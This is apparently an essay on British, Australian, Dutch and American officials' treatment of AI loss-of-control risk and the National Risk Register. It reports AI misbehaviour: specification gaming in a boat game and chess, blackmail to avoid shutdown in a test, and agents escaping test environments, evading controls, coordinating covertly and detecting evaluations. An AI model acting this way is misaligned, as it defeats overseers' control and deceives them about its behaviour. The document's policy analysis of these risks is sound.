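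By July the tone was very different. *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, was considering new regulatory powers. In his Sydney speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the defining question of AI safety was whether people would remain in control. He separated everyday harms from "frontier" risks and singled out "above all, misalignment", which he defined as systems pursuing goals that people did not intend.

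Charlton said a decade of evidence showed that this was "not science fiction", and gave three examples. In 2016 an AI system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. In 2025 a model that was losing at chess hacked the files that stored the pieces' positions. In a test at an AI company, a model given information about its planned shutdown used blackmail in 96% of trials. He added that this last case was an engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world.

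Charlton then argued that governments had to respond to risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", since it might be too late by the time the evidence was undeniable. British ministers, by contrast, had usually answered questions about superintelligence by saying that their institute was gathering evidence.

One objection is that anyone could say this about any imagined disaster, and governments would waste a great deal of money preparing for every danger whose proof might arrive too late. Charlton's examples partly answer this by showing that AI systems already cheat and evade instructions in tests, but they don't show how often this would lead to a disaster. The measures he announced were also fairly cheap. The government had set aside A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute, which was already testing advanced models, and it was supporting research into how people can supervise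 capable systems.

In his speech, the minister rejected the comparison with science fiction, named the danger and refused to wait for proof. But he offered testing and research as the response, and did not announce an emergency plan for loss of control.

### Which reasons recur

The table compares what officials in each country, or researchers working for them, have put on record. It leaves out motives that only critics have suggested.

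| Argument | Britain | United States (RAND study) | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worsens existing dangers | Yes | Yes, its main argument | Yes, its services' main argument | Yes, and it may create new ones |
| Too much is uncertain | More research | No response plan for AI | Follow events and adjust | Act before the evidence is complete |
| Comparison with fiction | Leaders reject it | Takeover is still a "thought exercise" | Extreme images distort the facts | A minister rejects it |
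| Something else covers AI | Chronic Risks Analysis and AI Risk Register | No such argument | EU AI Act | Existing laws and a general crisis framework |

The idea that AI worsens existing dangers appears in all four countries. It appeals to governments because each existing danger already has a department, a plan and a budget. A ministry that deals with cyber attacks, for example, can add AI to its work without creating a new post. The idea is also largely true of misuse. But it leaves no department responsible for takeover, because none already deals with an adversary that is not a person.

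The four governments that use this argument read much of the same research and talk to one another, so their agreement supports it less than four independent judgments would. Australia and Britain, for example, both support the International AI Safety Report, and in May 2026 the Australian institute signed an agreement to share testing methods with its British counterpart.

Officials cite uncertainty just as often, but they have drawn four different conclusions from it, so it can't explain any government's decision by itself. They must also have a view about whether it would be worse to prepare for something that never happens or to be unprepared for something that does.

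The division between acute and chronic risks seems much more specific to Britain. RAND considered sudden catastrophes and slow social disruption in the same chapter on AI. The Dutch analysts discussed "slumbering threats" in the same reports as their scenarios, and their method also has a category for "wild cards". Britain's separate list of chronic risks is therefore an administrative choice that officials could change.

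The American law took another approach to getting an answer from officials. It required them to consider even very unlikely threats, so nobody had to risk their reputation by proposing one. But a department can meet the requirement with a chapter that contains no response plan.

The comparison also weakens the theory that departments which promote AI keep takeover off the agenda. Critics abroad have suggested this too. In Australia, the campaign group Good Ancestors expressed concern in *Safe and Responsible AI* that the government might be disregarding catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit". Aerdts, who works in the Dutch economics ministry, did put opportunities before risks. But Charlton, whose job is to promote science and the digital economy, was the most worried of these officials, and the firmest dismissal came from the Dutch intelligence services and security coordinator,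 who have no AI industry to promote.

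## Which reasons did British ministers drop when they began to warn of loss of control in 2026?

Ministers stopped treating research as a full answer to questions about loss of control. They kept stressing uncertainty and growth, although by November the prime minister was citing uncertainty as a reason to act. They never withdrew what Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026, that AI is a chronic risk and that documents other than the National Risk Register (NRR) cover it. His reply was the closest any minister had come to explaining why the NRR omits loss of control, so the official case for the omission has not changed.

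### From July to December

In late July, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. An agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before the company noticed (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Andy Burnham became prime minister the same week (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, Carnegie Endowment).

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the government's account on 7 September, three days after Onwurah wrote to him about the incident. He described several cases, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to, and tried to get people to do things for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended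 channels.

Narayan said that all the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that some models treated the real internet as part of a simulation. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. But he added that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards. The caveats are fair but not very reassuring. Companies test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, so a test is a likely place for the first serious escape.

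The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, urged Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The government itself used the term on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider changing cyber security law to better protect hospitals and utilities from new dangers, including "AI loss of control risk". Five weeks later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on gaps in Britain's AI safety rules.

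Burnham gave the strongest warning on 30 November, when he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He had asked AISI to publish a letter about the growing risks that it had sent him the day before. On 2 December, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried about that risk.

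### Is it still enough to gather evidence?

In the winter of 2025–26, ministers repeatedly answered questions by saying that AISI was building an evidence base. By late September, Narayan was calling testing "good but clearly insufficient", according to Ahmed's (2026) report from the Labour Party conference, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

AISI then gave the best argument against waiting. Self reports that in the letter, its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human involvement, and wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". That makes it hard for a minister to cite AISI's research as a reason to wait.

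The evidence also depends on companies giving AISI access to their models. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to models before their release.

Even when evaluators have access to a model, their results can mislead, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested.

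The government still wants evidence, but ministers now describe preparations as well as research. The November Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Narayan told Parliament in September that £115 million would fund two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

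### What happened to "considerable debate"?

Ministers had often said that experts disagreed about superintelligence. As late as January 2026, the government told peers that people were still debating whether it was achievable, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Experts still disagreed in the autumn about what the risks are and how likely they are, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, says there are reasons AI progress could slow down as well as speed up. De Zoete and Burnikell said they were "highly uncertain" when they warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

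Burnham read that passage aloud to MPs, including the words "highly uncertain", and then called for an international agreement. In January, Lord Leong had treated similar doubts as a reason to worry about doing too much as well as too little.

The subject had also changed. In the winter, ministers were mostly answering questions about superintelligence, which may be years away. By November they were talking about AI agents that had already escaped from tests and companies that already use AI to build AI. People can find these developments worrying even if they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

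Narayan remained sceptical for longer that the danger was existential. At the September conference he said that very worried people in AI laboratories deserve to be taken seriously, but that the "logical loops" needed to make the danger existential were "quite significant and severe". He was more concerned about cyber attacks. He was answering a question prompted by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee whose warning on social media had been seen 175 million times. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, had put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Assuming the same risk each year, that is just over 5% in five years, which would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in the NRR.

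A long chain of argument is a good reason to lower an estimate, but the result may still be too large to ignore. For example, if the argument for extinction had four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, the conclusion would have about a 6% chance of being right. Narayan could therefore have held the same view of the argument in September and December but become more willing to say that it worried him.

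### Alarm and hype

British leaders still promise not to be alarmist, as Sunak did in 2023. Burnham said on 30 November that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to alarm people, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

McCallum, the head of MI5, became bolder. In October 2025 he had said he was choosing his words carefully and was not forecasting a film plot. A year later he said that human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", according to Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*. He still worried about exaggeration, and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI and other agencies, to "separate the bluster from the realities" and keep departments from giving the government competing views.

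That is a sensible way to deal with hype, because it leads to a better assessment of the risk. The centre could also help with a register entry, since officials from several departments would have to accept the same scenario. But the misuse McCallum feared most was using AI to make biological weapons, so loss of control may not be the centre's first concern.

Ministers have meanwhile come to rely more on what the companies tell them. Two days before his warning, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how concerned they were about the pace of progress. That will trouble anyone who suspects the companies of raising alarm to advertise their products. However, AISI, which has no AI models to sell, had its own incident over the summer that made it stop the activity concerned and investigate.

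### Growth stayed in every statement

Narayan began his September statement with economic growth, science and public services before turning to the incidents. In October the Cabinet Office said the new measures would help Britain use AI for "good growth and reindustrialisation". Burnham said in his warning that AI could create good jobs and drive growth.

Enthusiasm for growth therefore did not stop ministers from talking about loss of control. The business committee even argued that growth and safety support each other, because people will not adopt AI they don't trust. Using OECD estimates, it said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, but that recent incidents had damaged the trust this gain depends on. Ministers can repeat that argument without choosing between the industry and safety, which may be why they kept the growth language so easily.

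Growth may still affect what ministers are prepared to do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that they refused to support a ban on superintelligence and, in early October, were struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks to address. A few days later, Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Neither source gives growth as the cause, and ministers could have found the subject difficult.

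Fear of the United States now seems a weaker explanation for ministers' earlier silence on loss of control. Ahmed wrote in September that the White House had reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules on AI. Burnham still announced that Britain would seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### The answer nobody withdrew

No minister is known to have said that Jarvis's answer was wrong or out of date, but it no longer fits well with what the government says. In October the Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to respond to. An incident that moves too quickly for ordinary emergency procedures is acute in the normal sense of the word.

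Other chronic risks, such as animal disease, have register entries for their sudden forms. This weakens a reply the government could make, that AI as a whole is still a chronic risk and that separate arrangements are being made for sudden incidents.

Ministers also kept the related idea that AI mainly worsens dangers they already plan for. They raised loss of control in October while discussing cyber security law. In November Burnham linked his warning to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled. That attack is a reason to improve the government's cyber defences, but it appears to be a case of people misusing AI. Planners can learn little from it about an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, including those of the people who launched it.

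### What changed ministers' minds?

New evidence is the most obvious explanation for the change. Narayan made his statement about the summer's incidents, and Burnham quoted AISI's letter. But AISI had already written about a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in December 2025, and ministers kept talking about the evidence base. The incidents were different because AI agents had now reached real systems outside a test.

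The change of prime minister may also have mattered. Burnham had not spent years defending the old answers, and he brought the minister for AI into cabinet meetings. But he took office in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, so nobody can separate the effect of his arrival from the effect of the disclosure. AISI moved into the Cabinet Office at about the same time, which may have helped its warnings reach the prime minister, though no official has said so.

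Narayan dealt with AI under both prime ministers, so his statements are a partial test of whether the new prime minister or the new structure explains the change in what ministers said. In February he welcomed a move away from long-term questions. In late September, with Burnham in office and the reorganisation announced, he still played down the existential danger. By early December he had suggested that extinction worried him. Neither the new prime minister nor the new structure can easily explain that last change, since both were already in place.

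Between September and December, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also told the business committee about the safety concerns that had made them leave, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline, and AISI sent its letter. Narayan may also have been following his prime minister, since he spoke just after Burnham had changed the government's tone. His public words may not fully reflect what he believes.

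Public pressure grew over the same months. The Straits Times reported that Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July. He came close to admitting that politics played a part, though people may have been paying attention for the same reasons he was.

The campaign group ControlAI had been preparing politicians for this. By the end of July, more than 125 lawmakers backed its campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, which the government had not yet done. Baroness Berger, who led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would mean formal recognition, guardrails and serious investment in British AI.

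ControlAI already had about as many supporters in May, before ministers changed their tone, so its campaign was probably not enough by itself to cause the change. It may have made the change easier by showing that a politician could raise the subject without ridicule. The September letter from 70 lawmakers also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. He later promised to seek an agreement on AI safety, but without the ban. The government was about to chair the G20, however, and could have had that idea without the letter.

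### Has anyone promised an entry?

Nobody is known to have promised an NRR entry since the warnings began. Narayan did not mention the register in his September statement, nor did the prime minister's office when it announced Burnham's plans in November.

The business committee did not list the register's missing entry on loss of control among the ten gaps it found in Britain's arrangements. Most of the gaps concern what the law should require of AI companies, such as reporting incidents, giving evidence of safety before a release and protecting whistleblowers. The first gap, the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of thresholds for risk, is the most closely related. A register entry would partly fill it, because officials would have to say how likely they think loss of control is and how much damage they are planning for. The committee's priority was regulation, which suggests that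 Parliament is putting little pressure on officials to change the register.

Much of the work needed for an entry is nevertheless under way. The table compares the parts of an entry with what the government had announced by early December.

| Part of an entry | Announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Autonomous AI systems evading human oversight |
| Trigger | A review of how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses |
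| Response | Work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and part of the £115 million |
| Owner | A cabinet committee on AI chaired by the prime minister, but no named lead department |
| Likelihood and impact | No published scores |

Officials could do all this and still leave loss of control out of the register, because a minister's warning does not oblige any department to write an entry. Sunak's 2023 warning did not lead to one either. Credibility may therefore have been only one obstacle, and perhaps not the largest.

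The July 2026 edition of the register came out the week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the lack of an entry so far does not show that ministers have decided against one. The last three editions appeared 17 and 18 months apart. At that pace the next would be due around the beginning of 2028, although the government can update the register sooner if the risks change.
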